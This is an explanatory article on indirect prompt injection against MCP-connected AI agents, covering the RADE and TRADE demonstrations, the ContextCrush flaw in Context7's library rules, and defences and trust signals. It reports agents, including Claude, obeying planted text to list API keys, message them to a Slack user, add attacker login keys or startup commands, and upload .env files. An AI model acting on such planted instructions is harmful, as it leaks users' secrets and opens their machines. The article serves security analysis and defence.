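# Planted records that make AI agents find environment variables and send them out

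## How can a piece of text make an agent give away secrets?

A planted record is text that an attacker puts in a collection of documents so that an AI agent will retrieve it and follow the instructions in it. The collection may be a public website, a documentation service or a downloaded folder of files. In one form of the attack, the attacker instructs the agent to search the environment variables of the machine it runs on for access keys, then send any it finds to a place where the attacker can read them. Security researchers call this last step exfiltration. Radosevich and Halloran (2025) demonstrated the whole sequence with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in *MCP Safety Audit*.

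The attack relies on ordinary features of agents, their tools and the places where programmers keep their keys. The attacker doesn't need a password for the victim's machine or a bug in its software.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is a function, such as one that searches a database, reads a file or posts a message. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

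*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the loop that runs the company's coding agent, Codex. A program combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt. The model responds to the prompt with either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model answers the user without requesting another tool.

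In *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic gives the example of a user who types one line asking an agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. Larger tasks can chain dozens of tool calls in the same way, and the model picks each call based on the results before it.

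GitHub's *The agent loop*, a guide to the company's Copilot command-line agent, explains that the model receives the full history at every call: standing instructions, the user's message and all earlier tool results. A paragraph that a search returned at the third step can therefore still influence the tenth step.

The settings determine whether a person sees a call before it runs. Developers who use Anthropic's kit can approve certain tools in advance, block others or require approval for everything. When someone refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message and, according to Anthropic, typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

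### One agent, several servers

Before November 2024, developers usually had to write a separate connector for each data source they wanted a model to use. That month, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a common standard to replace those connectors. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through this standard. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced the first ready-made servers, which covered Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and the Postgres database, among others.

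MCP has since spread widely. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, two of its lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), counted more than 700 million downloads of its software kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. These figures clearly show growth, but they don't count users, because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly.

In the Model Context Protocol, an application that runs an agent is called a host and can connect to many servers at once. Under the protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should receive only the information it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full conversation and combines what the servers return.

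That separation protects one server from another, but the model reads all their outputs in one prompt and can copy a value from one server's result into a call to another. Users want this ability, because an agent that could read an error log but not mention its contents in a bug report would be of little use.

The standard lets the model choose which tool to call and leaves most of the checking to whoever builds the host. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that applications show users a tool's inputs before sending the call, to avoid malicious or accidental exfiltration. Both are recommendations ("SHOULD") rather than requirements ("MUST"), so a host can skip them and still conform. Sandboxes can leave gaps too. Codex runs commands in a sandbox that limits their access to files and the network, but Bolin noted in January 2026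 that the sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool; MCP servers have to supply their own protection.

### Why the keys are there

An API key is a code that a program sends with its requests to an online service. The service uses the key to determine whose account to charge and what to allow. Anyone who holds the key can generally make the same requests. The program needs the key whenever it runs, so the developer has to keep it somewhere the program can reach.

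The worst place to store a secret is the program's own code, because developers share code. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, detected about 28.6 million new secrets in public contributions to the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025, an increase of 34% (*The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026*, 2026).

The usual remedy is the environment variable, a named value that a running program inherits from its system. The Twelve-Factor App's *III. Config*, part of a set of guidelines for building web software, says that developers have separated keys from code properly if they could publish the code at any moment without compromising a credential. Environment variables meet this test because they are stored outside the code. Many projects also use a .env file, which stores such values on disk for the program to load when it starts. Model companies give their customers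 similar advice, as in OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* and Anthropic's *API key best practices*.

The advice is sound for preventing keys from being shared along with the code, but it isn't meant to hide them from programs on the same machine, which need to read them. An agent may be one of those programs. If it can run commands, or has a tool that reports the machine's settings, it can often read every variable that it or the tool has inherited. The names are also easy to guess. OpenAI recommends that teams consistently use one standard name for the variable that holds an OpenAI key. This helps colleagues share code, but it also means that an attacker who has never seen the machine can know what to look for.

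MCP puts more keys within an agent's reach, because a server that connects to a database or a chat service needs credentials for it. The security company Trend Micro observed in *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* that MCP configuration files have in practice become "the new .env file", with the secrets for many services in one place. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reported 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid. GitGuardian partly blamed popular setup guides, which often recommend writing keys straight into those files.

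What a thief can do depends on the key. A key to a database or file store can open the data inside. With a key to an AI service, a thief can run up charges, use up the account's quota and interrupt the owner's access. *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports the case of three developers in Mexico whose bill for Google's AI services rose about 455-fold after someone apparently obtained their key in February 2026. The developers described the case themselves in a Reddit post and did not say that an agent leaked the key.

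### How a stranger's text reaches the model

Agents often look things up with semantic search, which ranks texts by how closely their subject matches a question, even when they share few words with it. The collection of texts being searched is called the corpus.

A program first turns every text in the corpus into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A vector database stores the texts with their embeddings. When a question arrives, the program turns it into an embedding too, and the database finds the few texts whose embeddings are closest to it. Many systems measure closeness by the angle between embeddings. For example, "I forgot my password" and "Recovering access to your account" share no words, but their embeddings would be close.

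The search then returns the closest texts, and the program around the model adds them to the prompt, beside the user's request. The search compares only subject matter, not who wrote a text or why, unless the system's builders add a separate check. A planted record on the right topic can therefore rank next to a legitimate one.

### Why the model may follow it

Most software keeps instructions separate from data. A browser that displays a page containing the words "delete all files" deletes nothing, because it treats those words only as text to display. A language model lacks this separation because it receives its standing instructions, the user's question and the search results as a single sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of text.

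Developers label the different parts of a model's input. In OpenAI's system, each item in the initial prompt has a role, and system messages rank above developer messages, which rank above user messages. Tool outputs have their own label. Bolin explains that a role indicates how much weight the content should have. Training can teach a model to respect that ranking most of the time, but low-ranking text can still act as a command.

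Training a model to ignore every instruction in a tool result would not help either, because MCP relies on models acting on such text. Under its specification, applications should pass error messages to the model so that it can correct itself. In the specification's example, a booking tool rejects a date with a message that the departure must be in the future, and the model is supposed to correct the date. A user who asks an agent to follow an installation guide likewise wants it to follow instructions written by a stranger. The model therefore has to judge, case by case, whether an instruction serves the user's request, and an attacker can write one that appears to.

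Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this weakness indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, a model follows instructions found in material it reads, not given by its user. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues argued that once a model can retrieve text, an outsider can plant instructions in websites, code repositories or documentation files, for the model to retrieve when it answers somebody's question. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They also described an email assistant that could read a hostile message, gather its owner's personal data and send it away, with no human involved.

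Their experiments used Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications built on GPT-4, so the results don't show how easily a current model falls for such a text. The underlying prompt design has lasted longer. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) still held that agents cannot reliably tell legitimate operational information from malicious instructions. All three work for security and compliance companies, which have a commercial interest in the problem, but the way prompts are put together supports their claim.

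### The five links

For a planted record to deliver a secret, five things have to happen in order:

1. The attacker plants the record in a corpus that the victim's agent searches.
2. A search retrieves it, because it ranks among the closest few texts for a question the victim asks.
3. The model obeys the instructions in it.
4. A tool reads the secret, which requires both a key within reach and a tool that can reach it.
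5. A tool sends the secret to a place where the attacker can see it, such as a chat channel, a public comment or a web address.

Researchers usually give results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. For the whole chain, that rate is the product of the rates of the links, each taken on the condition that the earlier ones held:

P(leak) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

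If each of the five links held 80% of the time, the chain would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and if any link never held, the chain would never succeed. An experiment that starts with the planted record already in the prompt sets the probability of the first two links to 1, so its success rate can be much higher than an attacker would get in practice. But one public record can reach many agents. If ten thousand agents retrieve it and it works on one in a thousand of them, it causes about ten leaks.

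A piece of text can make an agent give away secrets even when all of the agent's tools work correctly. For example, a developer might ask an agent why an invoicing program cannot connect to a payment service. The agent has tools from three MCP servers: one searches public help articles, one reports the local machine's settings for debugging, and one posts questions to a public support forum. The search returns several articles about the error, including one by a stranger who asks people who see this error to post their full settings on the forum. The agent fetches the settings, including the payment key, and posts them.

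Errico and colleagues describe the same pattern as a leak across three systems, one that supplies the instructions, one that holds the data and one that provides the way out. They use the phrase "working as designed" only for a related case with no attacker, where an agent discloses secrets because doing so seems to help with the task. Even without the stranger's article, the agent here might still have pasted the settings into its question, since people on support forums often ask for them. A reviewer who checked the three servers one at a time would find nothing wrong, even with the forum server, which let the key out but reads no secrets itself.

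## What did the first demonstrations show?

In April 2025, five months after Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, Radosevich and Halloran published a demonstration in which Claude followed instructions in a planted record and leaked a key. They named the attack Retrieval-Agent Deception (RADE). A month later, Halloran published a variant, Total Retrieval-Agent Deception (TRADE), in which the planted text is on a web page. The US defence contractor Leidos funded both papers.

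In RADE, the attacker adds instructions to a file that looks like helpful material on some topic, then publishes it. The attack then depends on the victim to download the file, put it into a vector database, and later ask an agent to search that database for the topic (Halloran, 2025, *MCP Safety Training*). The attacker never contacts the victim or the agent, and doesn't learn when the search will happen.

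The topic works as a trigger, because the planted text does nothing until someone asks about that topic. Radosevich and Halloran chose MCP, which makes sense because someone who has just connected an agent to several MCP servers may well be collecting notes on how to use them.

### Four servers in one application

The victim in the demonstration used Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, on a Mac. Radosevich and Halloran connected the app to four MCP servers that provided 35 tools in total.

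| Server | What its tools do | Number of tools | Part in the key theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma | Build and search a vector database | 10 | Returned the planted text |
| Everything | Try out features of MCP; one tool lists environment variables | 7 | Listed the keys |
| Slack | Read and post messages in Slack, a workplace chat service | 8 | Sent the message |
| Filesystem | Read, write, move and search files | 10 | Subject of the planted text, but not called during the leak |

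The researchers' configuration file, printed in the paper, specifies how Claude Desktop starts each server and which environment variables the server receives. The Everything server received credentials for Amazon's cloud service, an OpenAI key and an access token for Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The Slack server received a token that let it act in one Slack workspace.

### Six calls from question to leak

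Before the theft, the researchers had Claude build a Chroma database that included the planted file. The file contained one sentence of praise for the Filesystem server's automatic forwarding of AI keys over Slack to a named person, a convenience that doesn't exist. The sentence was worded as a product description and contained no instructions to the model.

The user then asked Claude to search the database for information about MCP and to "perform any returned actions". The transcript shows six tool calls:

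1. Claude searches the Chroma database and gets the planted sentence.
2. It calls the Everything server's tool for listing environment variables, and the result includes the OpenAI key and the Hugging Face token.
3. It lists the channels in the Slack workspace and picks one called "ai-security".
4. It tries to post there and fails, because it hasn't joined the channel.
5. It lists the workspace's users and finds the person named in the planted sentence.
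6. It sends that person a direct message.

Claude then told the user that it had completed the action successfully, and offered to do more with the database.

Claude's comments between the calls show how it went from reading a description to acting on it. After the search, it wrote that the sentence suggested a "security monitoring feature" that detects and reports sensitive variables. Such products exist (GitGuardian sells one), so the reading wasn't absurd. Claude then gave the user's request to perform returned actions as its reason for checking whether there were any such variables. The two keys seemed to fit this reading, as did a channel with "security" in its name.

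Other information in the prompt contradicted the story. The prompt listed the Filesystem server's ten tools, none of which could send a message or read an environment variable. An automatic feature would also not have needed Claude to carry it out. Claude came close to identifying this contradiction in its final summary, where it wrote that it had performed the server's function "manually".

Claude had another chance to stop when the fourth call failed to post the message because it couldn't enter the channel. A cautious assistant might have asked the user what to do, but Claude treated the failure as a technical obstacle and looked for another way to deliver the message. Agents are supposed to work around errors, and in this case doing so helped the attacker.

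However, Claude's final message showed the user both stolen keys and named the person who had received them. A victim who read it could have cancelled the keys within minutes, but people don't always read an agent's summary closely when it reports success.

### How much the set-up helped

The transcript and configuration file show that the researchers had made several of the attacker's problems easier.

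#### The user's instruction

The user had told the agent to carry out whatever the search returned. In an ordinary indirect prompt injection, the user gives no such permission. The run therefore can't show whether Claude would have leaked the keys if the user had only asked what the database contained about MCP.

The result is still informative, because people do ask agents to follow guides written by strangers. Nobody who does so wants the agent to send private keys to another person. Claude had broad permission and failed to see its obvious limits. But a more ordinary request would have been a harder test of the attack, and the paper's transcript of the key theft doesn't include one.

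#### The keys

The researchers had put the keys where the attack needed them. According to the Model Context Protocol debugging guide, a server started on the user's own machine inherits only a limited set of environment variables, and the user has to add any others to the configuration. The tool that lists variables runs inside the Everything server, so it could report the OpenAI key only because the configuration gave that server the key.

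The Everything server didn't need an OpenAI key. Glama's *Everything MCP Server*, a directory page with the server's documentation, says that it is a test server for people who build MCP applications and isn't meant to be useful. The tool for listing variables helps them debug a server's configuration. In a more typical installation, each key would go to the server that needs it. The demonstration stored its Slack token this way, in the Slack server's settings, where the Everything server would not normally see it.

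The published configuration contains placeholders instead of real keys. The values in the transcript, which the researchers partly blacked out, were probably made up, since they look like random typing and reappear in a text file used to test another model. Using fake keys is the right way to run such a test, and it weakens the result only slightly because a model can't easily tell a fake key from a real one.

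Both papers describe all or most of the servers they used as shipping with Claude Desktop, which makes the set-up sound more common than it probably was. According to the Model Context Protocol guide to local servers, users add the Filesystem server themselves by editing a configuration file and restarting the application. A victim of this exact attack would have had to install a debugging server, give it valuable keys and leave it connected while doing other work. The official repository of Model Context Protocol servers includes a warning that its servers are educational examples and not ready for production. The Slack server used in the demonstration has since been archived there, and another company now maintains it.

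An attacker might not need the test server, though. The configuration gave the Filesystem server access to the user's whole home folder, which is where Claude Desktop on a Mac keeps its configuration file, along with any keys written in it. Radosevich and Halloran didn't try this in the RADE run, but in a separate test Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, found keys in a text file using only file tools.

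#### The approvals

According to the Model Context Protocol guide, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve every action before it runs. Neither paper discusses these approvals, and the transcript doesn't show whether the application asked for them during the RADE run. Either someone approved six requests, the last of which was to message a person the user had never mentioned, or the researchers had approved the tools in advance and no one was checking the calls. Real users do both, but the two cases call for different remedies.

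#### The recipient

The paper gives two different impressions of who received the keys. Its main text describes a notice to the whole company, and a caption explains that the Slack application, RadBlog, notifies every user in the organisation after it posts. In the transcript, Claude fails to post in a channel and sends a direct message to one person. Both could be true if RadBlog also notified everyone about direct messages, but the transcript contains no sign of this. The transcript records the agent's actions more directly, and it supports the narrower claim that one person received a message.

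In either case the recipient was inside the victim's Slack workspace, which fits poorly with an attacker who is a stranger and publishes a file for anyone to download. The Slack server's token worked in one workspace, so a stranger would normally need an account there to read the message. The planted sentence also named a member of the workspace, which an attacker couldn't do in a file meant for unknown victims. As performed, the key theft looks more like an attack by a colleague, or by someone who has broken into a colleague's account. An outsider would need a different last step, such as using a tool that can post to a public site.

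#### One successful run

Radosevich and Halloran published a demonstration but gave no success rate. A single transcript proves that an attack can complete all five steps, from planting the record to exfiltration. It can't show how often Claude would do the same thing, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt each time.

The run provides even less evidence about retrieval, because the user's question and the planted sentence were both about MCP, and Claude mentioned no other document in its comments on the search results. An attacker has a harder task when the search covers thousands of legitimate files as well as the planted one.

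A later benchmark, *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), includes a test of this attack, which it calls retrieval injection and credits to Radosevich and Halloran. The test gives an agent a legitimate tool for reading a database that contains a malicious instruction, then measures how often the agent carries out the attacker's action over many user requests.

### A second run, and the effect of wording

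Radosevich and Halloran also used RADE to gain access to the victim's machine. Many computers accept remote logins from anyone whose digital key matches one listed in a file in the user's home folder. The second planted file presented the attacker's key as part of a tip about the Filesystem server. When the user asked Claude to look up MCP in the database and perform the related actions, Claude added the key to the list.

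This run is a more realistic example of an attack by a stranger than the key theft, because it needs no test server, stored API key or account in the victim's Slack workspace. The attacker still has to find the machine, and the machine has to accept remote logins. Once logged in, the attacker can read whatever the victim's account can read, including any stored keys.

The paper demonstrated RADE only with Claude, but it tested both Claude and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on similar actions that the user requested directly. Both models completed at least one attack of each of three types: running malicious code, opening remote access and stealing credentials. Whether they refused depended heavily on the wording of the request.

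Llama showed the clearest contrast between requests with and without a stated malicious purpose. It searched a file for lines that mentioned OpenAI or Hugging Face and returned the keys, but refused a similar search when the user began by saying they wanted to steal information. It also added a line to a startup file to open the machine to outsiders, but refused to make the same edit when the user mentioned hacking someone.

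Claude behaved less consistently. In one conversation it refused to add a remote-access command to a startup file, even after the user claimed their boss would be angry and they would lose a million dollars. In another it made a similar edit. In a third it added a login key, then warned about the security risks. Halloran adds that Claude refused some malicious commands encoded as numbers but carried out the same commands in plain text.

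Halloran calls requests without such warning signs "falsely benign attacks" and concludes that the models' refusals relied heavily on alarming words. The Llama examples are consistent with that, but the users' stated intent is a simpler explanation. A model that understood both requests perfectly could refuse a user who announces a crime by saying "I want to steal" and still help one who asks to see the keys in their own file, since that user may have every right to them. The comparison can't show whether a model reacts to keywords or to stated intent.

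Under either explanation, a model has to consider what an action would do in order to catch a theft requested by a planted record. A model that looks for suspicious words would miss it, because the attacker has no reason to mention stealing, and the RADE sentence presented the theft as a helpful feature. A model that looks for a user with bad intentions would also miss it, because the user has none.

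These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, which newer ones have since replaced. A follow-up, *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026), tested five small open models on direct requests of this kind. Before any extra safety training, none of the models refused more than 35% of the requests.

### A scanner for MCP servers

Radosevich and Halloran also released McpSafetyScanner, a free program that checks MCP servers for weaknesses before people use them. It consists of a group of agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in the paper. The agents examine a server's tools and work out how someone could abuse them. They then search for related vulnerabilities and known fixes, and write a report for the developer or user.

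The researchers ran the scanner on the four servers from the demonstration and printed two of its reports. The first took about 47 seconds. It warned that an attacker could print the environment variables to find API keys, and add a login key to gain access. These were the central actions in the two RADE runs. Only the second report listed Slack as a way to send data out. It also warned that an attacker could fill the Chroma database with misleading or malicious content.

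The differences come from the agents' randomness, and the researchers suggest running more scans to find more problems. That is reasonable, but a user can't be sure when to stop, because a clean report could mean that a server is safe or that the agents missed something. The first report also contained generic advice about websites and file permissions that had little to do with these four servers.

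Radosevich and Halloran say that the scanner can catch the exploits behind their attacks. The two reports support this for the separate parts, identifying the tool that exposes the keys, the tool that can send them out and the database that can hold malicious content. Neither report describes how text from the database leads the model to use both tools.

### TRADE: a recipe with an extra line

RADE requires the victim to download a file, which gives a careful person a chance to look at it first. Halloran designed TRADE to remove that step. The attacker puts the planted text on a web page, and the agent itself reads the page and stores it in the database.

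The page in the demonstration was a long, ordinary recipe for vegan black bean chili, with tips on freezing and serving. The page ended with an instruction to use one of the Filesystem server's tools to change a file on the reader's machine. The instruction mentioned MCP so that a later search for that term would find it.

Halloran again used Claude Desktop, this time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three servers. Puppeteer controlled a web browser, Chroma ran a vector database, and Filesystem handled files. In both runs, the user asked Claude to add the page's contents to the database and later asked what it held about MCP.

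In the first run, Claude read the page, noted nothing suspicious and stored all of it, including the planted instruction. When the user asked about MCP, the search returned the instruction and Claude followed it, replacing the victim's list of accepted login keys with the attacker's key. The attack had now gone from a public web page, through the database, to an action on the victim's machine. It was clumsy, because anyone who used one of the deleted keys would have found that it no longer worked.

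In the second run, the instruction was to add a command to a startup file, which would let an attacker in whenever the victim restarted the machine or opened a new terminal window. Claude noticed the text when it first read the page, found it suspicious and left it out of the database, so the search found nothing relevant when the user later asked about MCP.

The attack should have ended there, but the user had also told Claude to perform any returned actions and had added "you have my permission". Claude noted that the suspicious text was missing from the database and reopened the web page to find it. It said the command could give someone remote access, then cited the user's permission and added the command to the file.

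Halloran takes this run as evidence that a model can recognise an attack and still carry it out, and uses it to argue for training models to refuse. The transcript supports that reading. It also shows that Claude went looking for the instruction after judging it suspicious, then wrongly treated it as covered by the user's permission. The user had given permission for actions that the search returned, and the search returned none.

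The same run is weak evidence that planted database records are dangerous, because retrieval failed and the database played no part in the final action. Only the first run shows the whole TRADE attack working as designed.

Both TRADE runs changed files so that an attacker could enter the machine. The attacker could then look for keys directly, which might do more damage than one leaked token. The agent did not read environment variables or send any to the attacker in either run. Halloran's set-up had no tool made for listing them, and its configuration file contained no API keys. Of the four RADE and TRADE runs, only the first RADE run had the agent itself take keys from environment variables and send them out.

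Halloran's statement that an attacker "need only post" malicious content online fairly describes the attacker's work, but the demonstrations also depended on the victim's actions. The victim saved a particular page to a database, later asked that database about an unrelated subject, and had a file-editing tool connected. People rarely search saved pages for unrelated subjects, such as searching chili recipes for information about software protocols. In the second run, the victim also gave explicit permission to act.

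A real attacker would choose a page whose subject matched the trigger, such as a guide to setting up an MCP server. Halloran suggests planting text on popular topics and waiting for companies' automated systems to collect it through MCP. Nobody would then need to pick the page, and the attack could reach many victims at once. Neither run tested this, because in both a user chose the page and asked for it to be stored.

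## How did a public documentation service expose coding assistants?

Context7 collects software documentation in advance and supplies it to coding assistants on request. Unlike the user in Halloran's TRADE runs, its users neither pick the web pages nor ask an agent to store them. In February 2026, Noma Security reported a flaw, which it named ContextCrush, that let a stranger use Context7 to send instructions to those assistants along with the documentation. In Noma's demonstration, a routine request for documentation led an assistant to search the developer's machine for .env files, upload their contents to a repository the attacker controlled, and delete local files.

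Context7, which belongs to the database company Upstash, gives AI models current documentation for software libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that programmers build on. Libraries change often, and a model that learned an old version may write code that no longer works. Context7 provides the documentation through an MCP server. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reported that the server had around 50,000 GitHub stars, which work like public bookmarks, and more than 8 million downloads. The article named Cursor, Claude Code and Windsurf as assistants that developers use with the server. By early November 2026, the server had more than 64,000 stars, according to the directory Enterprise DNA.

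### How Context7 chooses what to return

The Context7 server has two main tools, and both only look things up. The "resolve-library-id" tool finds a library, and "query-docs" fetches its documentation.

The first tool searches mostly by words. As Gules explains in *How Redis Search Powers Millions of Searches in Context7*, a match in a library's title counts for more than one in its description, and popular libraries rank higher. By default, another service then reorders the results. The agent picks from a list of candidates that includes details such as GitHub stars and trust scores. Gules counted more than 110,000 libraries that the tool can search.

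The second tool uses semantic search, but only within the library the agent has already picked. *Context7 Without Context Bloat* (Josh and Akar) describes how the tool searches a vector database, then another model keeps only the passages that best answer the query.

### The rules that came with a library

A library's owner can also write rules for the assistants that use the library. Context7's *Library Owners* describes these rules as guidelines that coding agents should follow and says they appear as recommendations beside the documentation. According to Context7, an owner can write up to 50 rules of 255 characters each, or about 2,000 words in total. One of the company's examples tells assistants to use environment variables for API keys and never write keys into code. This is good advice, and it shows that legitimate instructions in this part of the response can even cover how to handle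 secrets.

The library owner's rules probably bypass the semantic search. Context7's *Get documentation context*, a technical reference for developers, lists them in a separate field from the passages that the service ranks by relevance. This suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the rules accompany any documentation from the library, whatever the question. If they do, an attacker's rules would reach any agent that picks the attacker's library, even if their text doesn't resemble the victim's question.

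Anyone can add a public library to Context7, including one that belongs to somebody else. To claim a library and set its rules in the web panel, a person must also place a file containing a key in the library's GitHub repository, where Context7 checks it. This stops a stranger from claiming someone else's library, but an attacker can still easily become an owner by creating a repository and claiming it.

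The panel also gives owners usage data, including how many requests coding assistants made, which topics the requests covered and which countries they came from. The owner of a malicious library on Context7 could therefore see requests arriving, which the attacker in RADE could not.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Context7 passed owners' rules to assistants without filtering them. Upstash was already screening the documentation itself. *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025), which Upstash published two months before Noma's report, describes a model that scans each code snippet for injected instructions and blocks those it flags with high confidence. An attacker could have avoided that model by writing the instructions as rules instead of hiding them in a snippet.

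Upstash couldn't have used the same check on the rules, because legitimate rules are also instructions. A filter for rules has to distinguish harmful instructions from legitimate ones, which is harder than detecting whether a code example contains an instruction.

### From a documentation request to deleted files

In the demonstration, the attacker used a GitHub account to register a library, put the instructions in its rules, and waited for a developer's assistant to request the library's documentation.

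The developer may not know that the assistant has sent a request to Context7. Context7 recommends that users give their assistant a standing instruction to consult the service whenever they need code or library documentation. Users then don't have to ask for it each time, but a question about code can bring in a stranger's rules even if the user never mentions Context7.

In Noma's test, the response contained ordinary documentation and the attacker's rules. The assistant followed the rules and looked for .env files, sent their contents to the attacker's repository, and then deleted local files, which the rules described as a cleanup.

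Context7's server supplied the instructions, and the assistant carried them out with the access it already had to the developer's files and the internet. The server itself had only two lookup tools, so someone who reviewed it alone would have found no way to steal or delete anything.

The secrets were in files on disk, unlike in RADE. A developer who kept every key out of the assistant's own environment variables would still have been exposed if the assistant could open the project's .env file.

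The deletion makes the demonstration more alarming, but an attacker who wanted to use the stolen keys would probably leave the files alone to make the theft harder to notice. A developer whose files vanish will look for the cause and may cancel the keys.

Infosecurity Magazine's account doesn't name the assistant or its underlying model, or give a success rate. The later vulnerability record refers only to "connected AI coding agents". As with RADE, the demonstration shows only that the chain could work. The account also doesn't mention whether the assistant asked for permission before the upload. A developer who saw a request to send a .env file to an unfamiliar repository would have had a good chance of stopping the attack.

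Infosecurity Magazine also wrote that the agent had "no reliable way" to tell the malicious commands from the documentation. The agent couldn't distinguish them by origin, but their content was a clue, because no library needs to copy its users' keys to somebody else's repository. A successful demonstration doesn't show that models are generally unable to recognize this.

### How far the case matches RADE

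Both attacks use a search tool to deliver planted text and other tools to do the damage, but they differ at almost every step in between.

| | RADE key theft | ContextCrush |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the planted text | The victim's own vector database | A library's rules on a public service |
| How the agent came to read it | Semantic search matched it to the question | The agent requested documentation from the attacker's library |
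| The user's request | Search, then carry out whatever the search returns | Ordinary help with a library |
| Location of the secrets | Environment variables given to a test server | .env files on disk |
| Recipient | A member of the victim's Slack workspace | A repository the attacker controlled |

ContextCrush is the more realistic attack by a stranger, because it needed neither the user's blanket permission nor an account in the victim's workspace.

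Noma's demonstration provides less evidence about semantic search, because the planted text probably didn't have to compete with other passages for a place in the results. To match RADE fully, an attacker would have to hide the instructions in ordinary documentation, get them past Upstash's screening, and have them rank among the best answers to a developer's question.

The attacker still needed developers to use the malicious library. Infosecurity Magazine describes the attacker as waiting for this to happen, but doesn't estimate how long it would take. It might take a long time for a new library with an unfamiliar name. A copy of a famous library could attract more requests, but Upstash had taken measures against such copies.

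### What the trust signals measured

Upstash knew that attackers might try to imitate popular libraries. Its December 2025 post gives the example of two entries for Next.js, a widely used tool for building websites. One is the genuine project, and the other is a copy whose description calls it the "most comprehensive and trustable" documentation. The copy has the same quality score as the original and a few more code snippets, so an agent might well choose it.

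Upstash responded by scoring the reputation of the account that publishes each library. The score reflects the account's age, its followers, and the number and popularity of its repositories, and Upstash lowers it for copied repositories. In the example, the genuine entry is rated "High" and the copy "Low", so the agent picks the genuine one.

This is a sensible defence against impersonation, but it doesn't involve reading the rules. Someone who broke into a respected account would benefit from its reputation, and so would a maintainer who turned malicious. Noma also warned that people can manipulate GitHub reputation, popularity rankings and trust scores.

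To produce the quality score, which it calls a benchmark score, Upstash asks common questions about a library and has language models grade the answers that the documentation provides. A library with excellent documentation and one malicious rule could still score well. Owners can also change the benchmark questions for their own libraries, as Shannon notes in *Quality and Safety in Context7*, so the score isn't fully independent of the owner.

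The company has given conflicting accounts of how a library earns its "verified" badge. Shannon lists three ways: a trust score of at least 9, a place among the 100 most used libraries with a score of at least 6, or a claim by the library's owner. Context7's *Library Verification* instead says that an owner must claim the library before applying, and that staff then review the application within one to three business days. If Shannon is right, an attacker could have earned the badge by claiming a library, the same step that gave access to the rules in the web panel.

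The rules for the badge have since changed. Under Context7's *Verify Your Library*, an owner who applies gets the badge immediately if the library meets any one of several thresholds, such as 250 GitHub stars or a trust score above 7. Verified libraries also rank higher in searches. The badge is reasonable evidence that a project is established, but a user could easily think it means someone has checked the content for safety.

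Teams can use these signals more strictly by blocking libraries that fall below a chosen level. Gules shows a policy that admits only verified libraries with a trust score of at least 4 and minimum levels of popularity. Of 100,181 libraries, 22,611 passed. A policy like this would exclude most newly created malicious libraries, along with many honest but obscure ones, but not an established library whose owner added a harmful rule.

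### The fix and the vulnerability record

Noma reported the flaw to Upstash on February 18, 2026. Upstash started work on it the next day and on February 23 released a fix that sanitised the rules and added other safeguards. Noma published its findings on March 5. Infosecurity Magazine reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in a real attack.

The flaw received a CVE number, CVE-2026-75130, only on August 18, almost six months after the fix. CVE numbers identify known security flaws in a public catalogue that many companies use to check their software. *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, covers Context7 versions up to and including 2.1.2. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* credits Eli Ainhorn, a researcher at Noma, with the discovery.

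VulnCheck, the security company that issued the number, rated the flaw 6.4 out of 10, or medium. NVD has not published its own score. Infosecurity Magazine had called the flaw "critical", a label that applies only to scores of 9 and above on the same scale.

The details behind the score help explain the difference. VulnCheck judged the attack easy to carry out over the internet, requiring only a basic account and no unusual action by the victim. It recorded no damage to Context7, but high damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of other systems. The scale gives less weight to harm outside the flawed product. This makes some sense for comparing products, but understates the harm to a developer who has lost both keys and files. The score also leaves out how often a model would follow the rules, and nobody has published that rate.

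The version number in the record refers to the server program that connects an assistant to Context7, but Infosecurity Magazine describes the fix as a change to the platform, which Upstash runs. If the platform now filters the rules before sending them, people with an old copy of the program have probably had the same protection since February 23, though this is unclear from the record. The program had reached version 4.4.4 by November 2026.

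Library owners can still write rules, and assistants still receive them. Context7 now says a classifier checks each piece of public documentation for injected instructions and signs of malware before the service indexes it. That description doesn't mention rules, and Infosecurity Magazine doesn't explain what the sanitising removes, so outsiders can't tell whether Context7 would catch a rule that presented the theft as a helpful feature, as the planted sentence in RADE did.

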